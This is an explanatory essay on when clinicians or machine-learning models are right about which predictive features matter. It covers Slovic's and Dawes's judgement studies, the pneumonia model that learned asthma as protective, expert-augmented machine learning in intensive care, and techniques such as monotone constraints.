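Half of the patients in each row are suspicious, so drawing atypical eyes is unrelated to suspiciousness. But the clinician can recall 20 suspicious patients who drew atypical eyes, which feels like plenty of evidence. Watts and colleagues report that people rely mainly on this top-left cell when they estimate an association, although they need all four cells to estimate it correctly. The 80 unsuspicious patients with ordinary drawings are especially easy to forget because nothing about them stands out.

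An expert who is wrong to trust one sign from a test may be right to trust another, so it makes sense to check experts' beliefs one feature at a time. Scientific American's *What's Wrong with This Picture?* reports that the Rorschach is poor at identifying most psychiatric conditions, but lists schizophrenia and other thought disorders as exceptions.

### Stated and actual weights

Experts may also misreport how much they themselves rely on a feature. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, tested this with two stockbrokers. Broker A chose 11 factors as the minimum he needed to comfortably make a recommendation, including dividend yield, profit margins and the company's near-term prospects. Slovic then invented 128 companies. For each company, he set every factor to one of two values, such as high or low. Both brokers rated every company from 1 to 9 on whether to buy its stock, based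 on the chance of a substantial price rise in the next 6 to 12 months. Because the factors varied independently, Slovic could calculate how much each one shifted a broker's ratings.

Broker A gave an elaborate rationale for including each of the 11 factors, but only six had a statistically significant effect of their own on his ratings. Some of the others mattered in combination. He recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach, but their ratings of the same companies correlated at just 0.32. An analyst who asked the two brokers to rank these features would have got different answers from each.

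After the ratings, each broker divided 100 points among the factors according to how much he thought he had relied on each. Broker A's points came very close to his actual reliance, and Broker B's were less accurate. These results depend on how Slovic measured reliance. If one factor shifts the average rating by two points and another by one, their shares are 67% and 33%. Slovic also calculated an index based on squared effects, which would make the shares 80% and 20%, and by this index both brokers' stated weights were far off. He preferred the first measure partly because it agreed better with the brokers' own accounts, on the assumption that experts should have some insight into their weights. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that experts have this insight.

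A 1971 review by Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment*, found that people in such studies commonly overstated their reliance on minor features and understated their reliance on the few that drove most of their judgements. Some of this could be an artefact, since any index that squares effects makes accurate reports look too even. But Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They ran six experiments and argued that people are unaware of the factors that affect their judgements, according to *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977).

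None of this shows whether the brokers' weights were right, because imaginary companies have no future share prices. Testing that requires real cases with known outcomes. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* uses real patients and compares how strongly each clinical sign correlates with nurses' risk judgements and with what happened to the patients. If a sign correlates much more strongly with the judgements than with the outcomes, nurses probably overrate it. However, signs in real patients tend to be correlated with each other. If blood pressure and pulse change together, a nurse who looks only at blood pressure will produce judgements that correlate with pulse as well. The correlations therefore can't fully separate each sign's independent contribution, although the study treats them as indexes of it.

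### Good features, poor weights

Dawes (1979) was severely critical of experts' predictions, but he also wrote the best-known defence of their knowledge of features. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, he argues that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". He thinks people know what to look for and whether more of it is good or bad, but that a formula should combine the information.

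His evidence includes an analysis that he and Bernard Corrigan published in 1974. They compared people's accuracy on five sets of predictions with that of several formulas that used the same information. One formula was a model of each judge, fitted to the judge's own predictions, which applies that person's implicit weights consistently. Another used random weights whose signs the researchers had fixed in advance, and a third weighted all features equally. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

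| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
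| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The third and fourth columns are the most relevant to a dispute over a ranking. If the judges had known which features mattered most, their weights should have beaten random ones, but they did so clearly only for the ellipses. The results were about equal for the psychiatric patients and the Illinois judges, and the judges' weights did worse in the two Oregon comparisons. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judges, because the researchers made sure the random weights had the right signs, while a judge could get a sign wrong.

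The fourth row concerns graduate students in psychology at Oregon. The features were an entrance test score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the student's previous college. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later opinion of the students, although Dawes could calculate this for only 23 of the 111 students. The sum of the three standardised features, equally weighted, correlated at 0.48. A regression fitted to half the students and tested on the rest reached 0.38, so the fitted weights predicted faculty opinion less well than equal weights did.

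Equal weights sometimes predict better than regression weights because the sample is small. Dawes writes that a regression needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per feature before its weights beat equal ones on new data. Equal weights predicted students' grades better with only nine cases per feature, but regression was clearly better in the psychiatric study, which had 78 patients per feature.

### A worked comparison

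Suppose surgeons want to predict the severity of complications and choose three features: age, frailty and poor kidney function. All three are standardised and uncorrelated, the outcome is standardised too, and the true weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 (all invented). If a score gives feature *j* the weight *w* and its true weight is β, the correlation between the score and the outcome is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j \beta_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

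The surgeons know only that all three features are bad for patients, so they give each a weight of 1. Their score has a correlation of (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2)/√3 = 0.52. The true weights would give 0.54, so not knowing the ranking lowers the correlation by only 0.02.

An analyst fits a regression to 20 past patients, so each estimated weight is typically off by about 0.22. The weights might come out as 0.62, 0.08 and −0.02, which would make frailty look almost irrelevant and poor kidney function slightly protective. In new patients, predictions from these weights have a correlation of 0.43 with outcomes. The average correlation is about 0.45 over many samples of 20 patients, and it rises to 0.53 with 200 patients. If the features are normally distributed, the regression starts to predict better than the surgeons' score at roughly 75 patients, or 25 per feature, which is close to Dawes's rule.

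The same formula shows which mistakes by the surgeons would be costly.

| The surgeons' score | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| Three features, equal weights | 0.52 |
| Kidney function left out | 0.49 |
| Ranking upside down (weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4) | 0.46 |
| One irrelevant feature added | 0.45 |
| Direction of kidney function reversed | 0.29 |
| Direction of age reversed | 0.06 |

Ranking the features exactly backwards does less damage to a score than reversing the direction of the weakest one, so an expert's knowledge of direction is much more useful than an opinion about which feature should come first. But when one feature dominates, the surgeons need to know which it is. If the true weights were 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05, equal weights would reach just 0.35, compared with 0.50 for the true weights.

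Illusory correlation can lead experts to include irrelevant features. If the surgeons add one irrelevant feature that they believe matters, the correlation falls from 0.52 to 0.45, and with three such features it falls to 0.37. A regression with enough data would give these features weights near zero, but an equal-weighted score counts them as much as the relevant ones.

The evidence that experts are good at choosing features is weaker than Dawes suggests. In most of these comparisons, researchers supplied the information, and the ten facts about each Illinois student already predicted academic success. Dawes also cites Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long patients survived, but the signs they recorded did when Einhorn used them in a regression. The doctors had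 recorded useful information, but the regression set the direction of each sign as well as its weight, so the result doesn't show that the doctors knew which signs were bad.

Bank loan officers did less well in a study by Robert Libby, who let 43 of them choose five financial ratios and asked which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they were right about 74% of the firms. Dawes points out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, which was better than 31 of the 43 officers did.

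### Trusted features that predict little

Practitioners sometimes trust features that sound much more relevant than they are. R. Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon (2005), in *The Characteristics of Persistent Sexual Offenders*, pooled 82 studies covering 29,450 sexual offenders. Deviant sexual interests and an antisocial orientation were the main predictors of sexual reoffending. Denial of the crime and lack of empathy for the victim had little or no relationship with reoffending, although treatment programmes commonly address both.

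What an offender says in an interview may be a poor measure of the trait that matters. Denial understandably worries therapists because it suggests that the offender hasn't changed, but it could also come from shame or fear of consequences. Likewise, an offender who wants early release has a strong reason to express empathy. The pooled result doesn't rule out that denial matters for some kinds of offender, but a risk score that gave it a large weight for everyone would probably be less accurate.

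Emergency doctors ask patients with chest pain about smoking, high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes and family history because these are well-established risk factors for coronary disease. In *Do Patients' Coronary Risk Factor Reports Predict Acute Cardiac Ischemia in the Emergency Department?*, Jayes and colleagues (1992) tested whether these factors predict acute cardiac ischaemia, which means that the heart muscle is short of blood. In women, none of the factors made ischaemia significantly more likely. In men, only diabetes and family history did, and they were much less informative than the patient's symptoms and electrocardiogram. Richard Body and colleagues (2008) later found that counting a patient's classic risk factors was of practically no use for diagnosing a heart attack in the emergency department.

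The doctors are right that smoking causes heart disease. But this helps predict who will develop the disease over decades, while the emergency doctor needs to know whether today's pain is a heart attack. A model can rank smoking near the bottom for the second question without contradicting what the doctors know. It is worth asking which outcome the expert has in mind before overriding such a ranking.

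Experts can also correctly rank a feature as important and still give it too much weight. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to predict which emergency patients would benefit from testing for a heart attack, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors tested many patients at low predicted risk and failed to test many at high risk. They relied on too few features and gave too much weight to salient symptoms, especially those that fit the stereotype of a heart attack, such as chest pain. Chest pain is informative, so these doctors would have been right to name it as an important feature, even though they overweighted it when deciding whom to test.

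This evidence comes from observing what doctors did rather than asking them, which is an advantage because people are poor at reporting how much weight they give each feature. But a doctor might test a patient with chest pain to reassure the patient or avoid a lawsuit, and the decision would then overstate how strongly the doctor believes that the pain signals a heart attack.

### When experience teaches which features matter

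Daniel Kahneman is known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and others whose quick judgements are often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

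The ellipse task in Dawes's table fits this account. It was the only task in which people's own weights clearly beat random ones. A fixed formula determined each ellipse's value from its size, shape and greyness, and participants learned the correct value after every trial. They were not professionals, so the fixed formula and immediate feedback are a more likely explanation for their success than expertise.

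Few professionals have both the prompt feedback and the regular patterns they need to learn which features matter. An emergency doctor who reads an electrocardiogram may have a blood test within hours that helps to confirm or exclude a heart attack, so the doctor's beliefs about the electrocardiogram have a good chance of being right. A therapist who treats sexual offenders may wait years to learn whether a man reoffended, or may never find out. Stockbrokers see prices every day, but the market is so irregular that they learn little from them.

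Feedback can also mislead. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them less attentively, and gets the small tip he predicted. University admissions officers see their favoured candidates succeed, but some of that success is due to the programme. Slovic and colleagues add that people misremember their past predictions in hindsight. In one study, people remembered giving events that later happened higher probabilities than they actually had. Dawes therefore recommends that clinicians write down predictions about their patients in advance, so that the failures are as easy to find as the successes.

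Even good feedback on individual cases may not teach someone which features matter. A doctor who learns that a smoker with chest pain had a heart attack still doesn't know whether smoking made the difference, because the patient was also 70 and had an abnormal electrocardiogram. To learn how much smoking matters, the doctor would have to compare heart attack rates in similar smokers and non-smokers across hundreds of cases, which nobody does reliably from memory. Kahneman and Klein's conditions are therefore harder to meet for beliefs about a feature's weight than for judgements of whole cases. A doctor who recognises a sick patient at a glance could still be wrong about which sign revealed the illness.

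These conditions apply to intuition, but experts also learn about features in other ways. A pharmacologist may know from randomised trials that a drug lowers blood pressure, and a laboratory manager may know that a test changed its units in March. Neither needs years of feedback on patients to be right, and other people can check both claims. The cardiologist who objects that C-reactive protein rises with an infected tooth is also relying on established physiology. But if the same cardiologist says that the protein should rank fourth instead of first, that is a claim about weights, and experts' intuitions about weights have a much poorer record.

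## When experts and a model disagree about a feature, who turns out to be right?

The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective comes from an American project of the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Gregory Cooper, Rich Caruana and colleagues tried several kinds of model. One kind produced readable if-then rules, one of which gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Any lung specialist would object, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

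In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained why a model had linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The link was real, and the model had learned it correctly.

An invented example shows why the rule was still dangerous. Suppose pneumonia kills 11% of patients without asthma, 20% of asthmatic patients on ordinary care, and 6% of asthmatic patients in intensive care. If 90% of asthmatic patients go to intensive care, their recorded death rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%. A model trained on these records predicts that patients with asthma have a third less risk, which is accurate for this hospital. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk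 below 8%, asthmatic patients lose the treatment that kept their death rate at 7.4%, and at least 200 in every 1,000 die instead of 74.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients among them went to intensive care too. If a doctor corrected the model to predict 20% for asthmatic patients, its measured accuracy would fall. The doctor can see the danger without any intuition about the model's weights, because she knows what the hospital routinely does for patients after recording their features and before recording their outcomes.

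The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one of its datasets they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the asthma problem was fixable, but the researchers worried about similar patterns that nobody could see inside a neural network. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, so a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

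Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, with a model that experts can read and edit. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few joint terms for pairs of features. The asthma pattern appeared again. An expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the curve and retraining might not be enough, because the 46 features also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could take over some of asthma's weight.

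The new model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, receive earlier and more aggressive care, but they recommend further investigation before anyone edits the curves. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) mentioned that asthmatic patients often seek care sooner, so they may be less ill when they arrive. Part of their lower risk could then be valid even for triage. Measuring how much of it comes from earlier arrival rather than intensive care would require withholding that care from asthmatic patients, which would be unethical. The doctors were right that the effect was unsafe to act on, but the correct weight could not be determined from their judgement or the data.

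### Features that record what clinicians did

Doctors' decisions about testing can affect a model, just as their treatment decisions can. In the pneumonia data, most patients have a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The zero means nobody measured it or somebody assumed it was normal. The model assigns these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. A kidney specialist who read the curve as physiology would be puzzled by the dip at zero, where the feature reflects a doctor's first impression of the patient.

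Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model can predict from such behaviour. They used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals. These records list the tests, drugs and services each patient received on the first day, but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. The table compares their models' AUCs with published results for models that used full medical records.

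| Outcome | First-day charges | Full medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison is rough because the full-record models came from only two hospitals. Clinicians' suspicions also can't account for all of the 0.89. The billing models used patients' demographic details and some facts about the provider, and these alone achieved most of the accuracy. A charge for a drug also often reveals an established diagnosis. Still, a model can evidently come close to the best results without any measurements of the patient's body.

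Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test. The result is normal and the doctor rules the condition out, but a model that relies on the order still predicts a high risk. The doctor is right about this patient, although patients for whom doctors order the test do worse on average, as the model predicts. The timing of a test can be informative in the same way. Patients with normal white blood cell counts from tests at unusual hours had lower three-year survival than patients with abnormal counts. An expert who ranked the result above the hour of the test would be right about the biology but might make the predictions worse.

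The asthma model endangered patients by reversing an effect, whereas a model that relies on test orders mainly misleads doctors, because its score reflects their own suspicion but looks like independent evidence. A doctor who sees a high score may order more tests, which could raise the score again.

Image models can pick up the equivalent of a test order. John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that a neural network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays had also learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, partly from the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. If each hospital supplied 1,000 images, a model that used only the marker would reach an AUC of 0.79 with no information about the lungs. The marker would be useless at a third hospital. Radiologists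 would clearly be right to reject it as a feature, but they could do so only if someone showed them that the model was using it.

### How expert-augmented machine learning works

Researchers found the asthma rule by reading a model's rules. In *Expert-augmented machine learning* (2020), Efstathios Gennatas, Jerome Friedman and colleagues turned this reading into a procedure of the same name and used it to predict hospital deaths among intensive-care patients. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues later applied it to children on ventilators and set out the steps in detail in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (2025).

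First, gradient boosting builds many shallow decision trees, and software converts them into yes-or-no rules. Each rule, such as "younger than 10 and breathing fewer than 30 times a minute", defines a subgroup of patients. A type of regression called LASSO then gives most of the unhelpful rules a weight of exactly zero, leaving a list short enough for people to read.

Clinicians next see a summary of each subgroup beside a summary of all patients, and rate whether the outcome is more or less likely in the subgroup. They work blind, without the subgroup's actual outcomes, so the model can't influence their answers. The researchers rank the rules twice, once by the outcomes in the training data and once by the clinicians' average rating. The disagreement over rule *r* is

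$$D_r = \frac{\text{model rank}_r - \text{expert rank}_r}{SD_r}$$

where *SD* is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings. Dividing by it gives more importance to disputes in which the clinicians agree with one another. In the study of children, the rankings of one rule were 22 places apart (11th and 33rd), and those of another were only 6 places apart (4th and 10th). The clinicians' ratings had standard deviations of 1.06 for the first rule and 0.33 for the second, so the disagreement scores were similar, at about −21 and −18.

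Finally, the researchers refit the model in one of two ways. The "hard" version removes the most disputed rules. The "soft" version keeps them all but makes it costly for disputed rules to have large weights. With β for a rule's weight and λ for the overall strength of the penalty, it minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_r |D_r|\,\beta_r^2$$

The penalty applies only to rules on which the two rankings disagree. It shrinks their weights towards zero but never changes their sign. For a rule like the asthma one, it would weaken the false protective effect without turning asthma into a risk factor. Experts who want to set a feature's direction need a different tool, such as a monotone constraint.

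Dividing by the standard deviation is justified only if experts who agree are more likely to be right. This isn't always true, since the psychologists who interpreted patients' drawings agreed closely about signs that predicted nothing. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' input would be useless if they all shared a bias.

### Sorting the disputes in intensive care

Gennatas and colleagues obtained 126 rules and asked 15 clinicians to rate them. The clinicians' ratings matched the data for most of the rules. The researchers then examined the rules where the ratings and the data differed most and judged what had gone wrong in each case.

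| Disputed feature | Source of the disagreement | Who was right, according to Gennatas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coma score of intubated patients | The data did not record their level of consciousness properly | Clinicians |
| Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen supplied | Software had filled in missing values | Clinicians |
| Advanced age | Clinicians rated the risk too high | Model |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Clinicians rated the risk too low | Model |
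| Bilirubin, a marker of liver trouble | Clinicians rated the risk too low | Model |

The usual coma score grades how well patients speak, move and open their eyes. A patient with a breathing tube can't speak, and sedatives suppress the other responses, so the score is a poor measure of brain function unless staff allow for both. Clinicians know this from using the score, but the recorded numbers alone don't show it.

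The oxygen ratio had a subtler fault. Hospitals tend to measure it in patients on ventilators, and when software fills in a typical value for everyone else, that value indicates that a patient was probably not on a ventilator. The ratio ranked first for both the model and the clinicians, but for different reasons. Clinicians regard a low ratio as a sign of damaged lungs, whereas the model relied on it partly as an indicator of ventilator use. Comparing the two importance rankings would have missed this, because they agreed on the top feature. The clinicians' ratings of specific subgroups, defined by thresholds on the ratio, revealed the fault.

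The clinicians were right about how numbers had entered the records, but seem to have been wrong about how much a genuine risk factor matters. This fits Dawes's view that experts know what to look for but weight it badly. However, the evidence that the clinicians were wrong is weaker. Anyone can verify that a coma score is unreliable in a sedated patient, but the conclusion that clinicians misjudged the risk of old age rests on death rates in one Boston hospital's records. Doctors may keep the frailest old people out of intensive care because they are unlikely to benefit. The old patients in the data would then be unusually robust, and a clinician who rated the risk for old patients in general would appear to overestimate it.

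The conclusion about blood urea nitrogen has some outside support. In the pneumonia model, patients with levels between 50 and 200 had a higher risk than those below 30, which Caruana and colleagues consider consistent with medical knowledge. This confirms that the feature matters in other patients, but it doesn't show that clinicians generally underrate it.

Removing highly disputed rules improved predictions on a separate sample of patients but not on the original test set. When Gennatas and colleagues kept only the rules on which the clinicians' judgement matched the data, the model became worse. This restriction removes the faulty coma scores, but it also removes anything the clinicians didn't already believe, including what they could have learned from the data about kidneys and livers. It therefore makes more sense to inspect a highly disputed rule than to delete it.

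### Children on ventilators

Digitale and colleagues used the same procedure to predict whether a child in intensive care would come off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later, without needing the tube again within 48 hours. They trained the model on 682 children from one unit, tested it on 172 later patients from the same unit, and used 238 children from a second unit for the external test. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated the 46 rules that the procedure produced, and half of the clinicians finished within 20 minutes. Their average ratings matched the data fairly well, accounting for 66% of the variation between rules in how often children came off the ventilator.

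| Version of the model | AUC, internal test | AUC, external test |
|---|---|---|
| No expert input | 0.8171 | 0.7912 |
| Penalties on disputed rules | 0.8123 | 0.7957 |
| 1 disputed rule removed | 0.8142 | 0.7970 |
| 3 removed | 0.8144 | 0.7986 |
| 5 removed | 0.8130 | 0.7971 |
| 7 removed | 0.8096 | 0.7967 |
| 10 removed | 0.8081 | 0.7945 |
| 11 removed | 0.8084 | 0.7956 |

The main comparison uses the version without the three most disputed rules. Its AUC was slightly lower in the internal test (0.814 against 0.817) and higher in the external one (0.799 against 0.791). The external gain of 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013) means that the model ranked about seven more pairs of cases per 1,000 correctly. Digitale and colleagues say a difference this small is unlikely to matter clinically. They suggest that the two groups of children may have been too similar for expert input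 to help much, since both units belong to the same academic medical centre.

This version was also the best of seven, with no further dataset for choosing between them, and picking the highest of several results exaggerates the gain. However, all seven versions had a higher external AUC than the original model, and for three of them the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than its size, although the seven versions are far from independent because they share most of their rules and all of their test patients. A hospital relying on the internal test alone would have rejected the experts' advice.

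Removing a single rule produced more than three-quarters of the gain. The rule described children who had been on the ventilator for exactly 12 hours, were slightly less sedated than average, and had not been judged ineligible for a breathing test some hours before. In the training data, none of them came off successfully 12 hours later, so the model gave this group the lowest chance of success. The clinicians gave it the fourth-highest chance out of 46. The success rate was above zero in both test sets, so the model had learned a pattern that did not hold for new patients.

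The clinicians may still have been right for the wrong reason. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians took the rule to describe children who were ready to breathe unaided after 12 hours, when it meant only that 12 hours had passed. The study's design probably contributed to the rate of zero. It excluded children who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator, so a child at the 12-hour mark could hardly come off successfully within the next 12 hours and stay in the study. A statistician might have questioned the rule without asking any clinicians. Comparing the clinicians' choice of rules with a purely statistical method for removing unstable ones would help measure what the clinicians added.

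Other disputes resemble those in the adult study. The clinicians thought children with low coma scores and low airway pressure had a poor chance, and ranked the rule 4th from the bottom, while the model ranked it 30th. They had rated another rule about low coma scores similarly, and the model's ranking of that one was closer to theirs. Digitale and colleagues think the disputed rule may be spurious. They are less confident in the clinicians' view that weeks on the ventilator made success much less likely. Nearly all children come off eventually, so the model may have been closer to the truth.

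Agreement between clinicians and the model also needs careful interpretation, because the model counts a child as not successful whenever nobody tried to remove the tube. Digitale and colleagues concede that it mainly predicts when clinicians choose to try. When clinicians rate these rules correctly, they are partly predicting their colleagues' decisions. The model would class a child who could have breathed unaided a day earlier as a failure, and so would any clinician who shares the unit's caution.

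### Editing rules and writing them

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, let experts change rules as well as remove them. The study aimed to warn intensive-care staff of dangerously low blood pressure or oxygen up to three hours ahead, using vital signs that monitors recorded every second. A random forest trained on patients at a hospital in Guangzhou, China, supplied 3,198 rules, and LASSO reduced them to 389. Three experts scored how plausible each rule was. The procedure dropped a rule they found implausible only if its accuracy was also in the bottom third, so a clinically odd rule could stay if it predicted well. This avoided the mistake of keeping only what experts and data agree on.

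This review left 180 of the 389 rules. The double test can't explain all 209 removals, because at most 130 rules could be in the bottom third for accuracy. Wang and colleagues also excluded rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling. A panel of 15 experts then looked at the patients flagged by each remaining rule, and changed or added conditions. Software reset the thresholds afterwards.

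The F1 score combines the share of events that a system catches with the share of its alerts that are correct, and a perfect system scores 1. On other patients from the same hospital, the F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.56 after the experts' work. In an external test on American patients, the final system scored 0.53. The random forest scored 0.46 with its default alert threshold and 0.48 with a threshold chosen to maximise F1.

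This gain is larger than the one for children on ventilators but harder to credit to the experts, because the selection of rules, the new conditions and the reset thresholds all contributed. The expert-edited system also gave less warning than the random forest with the F1 threshold. In the external test, it caught 1,045 of the 2,529 events, with a median warning of 20 minutes, while the random forest caught 1,109, with a median of 40 minutes. The F1 scores imply that about 74% of the edited system's alerts were correct, compared with 53% of the random forest's. A nurse overwhelmed by false alarms would prefer the edited system, but a doctor who needs time to prepare a treatment might prefer the random forest.

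Experts had also helped to define the events the system was supposed to predict. If a patient's blood pressure fell and the records showed no treatment, experts decided whether treatment would have been appropriate. In the American data, 27% of all events were circulatory ones counted this way. Some of the gain could therefore come from rules that match experts' idea of an emergency better than the original rules did. Patients' survival would be a more independent test.

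Experts may find it easier to criticise a rule than to write one. Before training a model, Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues asked an expert which symptoms should trigger an alert (*Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, 2024). The 214 patients had recorded their symptoms in a smartphone app, and 40 of them had needed unplanned consultations or hospital stays. The expert wrote seven conditions, such as strong diarrhoea, or fever with fatigue, joint pain and cough. These conditions detected none of the 54 events.

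The symptoms the expert chose are all reasonable warning signs. The conditions may have failed because of their thresholds, which the researchers took from a standard scale of symptom severity, or because some required several symptoms on the same day.

The machine-learned rules did only slightly better. In the test set they caught 6 of the 32 diary entries that should have triggered an alert, and raised 122 false alarms. Trojan and colleagues penalised a missed entry ten times as heavily as a false alarm. By that standard the rules incurred 382 penalty points, while never raising an alarm would have incurred 320. Two oncologists then reviewed seven rules learned from the whole dataset and found six of them reasonable and useful. They also suggested changes, such as making one rule also require nausea, fatigue or pain. The researchers could test only one of the suggested changes. It made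 the alerts more precise, but they caught fewer events. The study shows that doctors can understand and criticise such rules, but provides almost no evidence about whether their criticisms are correct.

### A disagreement of 359 places

Perhaps the most extreme published disagreement over a ranking concerns urinary tract infection. In *Clinical Validation of Explainable Deep Learning Model*, Chi, Moghadas-Dastjerdi and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict death within 30 days, using Taiwanese insurance records of patients who had suffered a cardiac arrest in hospital. They then used SHAP values to rank the diagnoses by their contribution to the predictions. Eight physicians, who did not know the outcomes or the predictions, read the diagnoses of 402 patients and rated the risk of death at each visit. Both rankings had the same top five diagnoses: respiratory failure, sepsis,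 pneumonia, shock and acute kidney injury. But urinary tract infection ranked 6th for the model and 365th for the physicians.

The rankings exaggerate the disagreement. Chi and colleagues calculated both of them by subtracting the share of low-risk visits that included a diagnosis from the share of high-risk visits that did. The physicians never ranked any diagnoses themselves. For the model, urinary tract infection appeared in 16.5% of high-risk visits and 10.6% of low-risk ones, a difference of about 6 percentage points. Acute kidney injury, one place higher, scored 14 points, and the diagnosis in 10th place scored 3. The model's results are therefore much weaker evidence of the infection's importance than sixth place suggests.

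The formula also depends heavily on how common a diagnosis is. Cardiac arrest scored only 8 points based on the physicians' ratings because few visits listed it, even though it never appeared in a low-risk visit. A common illness that doctors consider mild appears in many low-risk visits, so its score can become negative and its rank can fall by hundreds of places. If the formula had compared the average risk of visits with and without each diagnosis, the physicians and the model might have seemed much closer.

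Chi and colleagues think the physicians were right. Many patients with urinary tract infections also had pneumonia, respiratory failure or sepsis, and the network may have attributed some of the effect of these more dangerous conditions to the infection. The frequencies partly support this view. Among the 402 patients, urinary tract infection was the second most common diagnosis in records without a death within 30 days, but the fifth most common in records with one.

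However, the study used the physicians' opinions as its benchmark, so any disagreement counted against the model. Urinary tract infections are common in elderly patients and in those with several other illnesses, so a network with little other information about a patient's condition could use the diagnosis as a sign of frailty. The insurance records contain no vital signs or laboratory results, so the diagnosis might provide information that the physicians would normally get from examining the patient. Comparing death rates with and without a urinary tract infection among patients of similar age who have the same other diagnoses could help settle the disagreement, and the full dataset of 168,693 people should be large enough for this.

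## What happens to accuracy when expert knowledge is built into the model?

When a hospital accepts an expert's objection, its developers can correct the model for all later predictions, so doctors don't have to override the score patient by patient. Expert-augmented machine learning does this by removing or weakening disputed rules. Monotone constraints, hand-editing and priors on coefficients act directly on the direction, shape or size of a feature's effect.

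### Three ways to correct a model

For the surgeons' score, the regression on 20 past patients made poor kidney function look slightly protective. The surgeons object that poor kidney function can't protect anybody. The table compares how these techniques change the regression's weights.

| Correction | Age | Frailty | Poor kidney function | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.43 |
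| Monotone constraint on kidney function | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Kidney function set to 0.2 by hand | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Prior of 0.3 for every feature, with each weight moved halfway | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| True weights | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.54 |

A monotone constraint rules out a negative weight for kidney function, so the fitted weight is zero. In a model made of decision trees, the software enforces the constraint while it builds each tree. It rejects any split that would give patients with higher values of the feature a lower predicted risk, and it stops later splits from undoing that order. Every tree then satisfies the constraint, and so does their sum. The constraint still allows a feature to have no effect. If developers constrained a pneumonia model so that asthma could never lower the predicted risk, the model would probably give asthma no effect, because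 the records link asthma to lower risk, contrary to the lung specialists' judgement.

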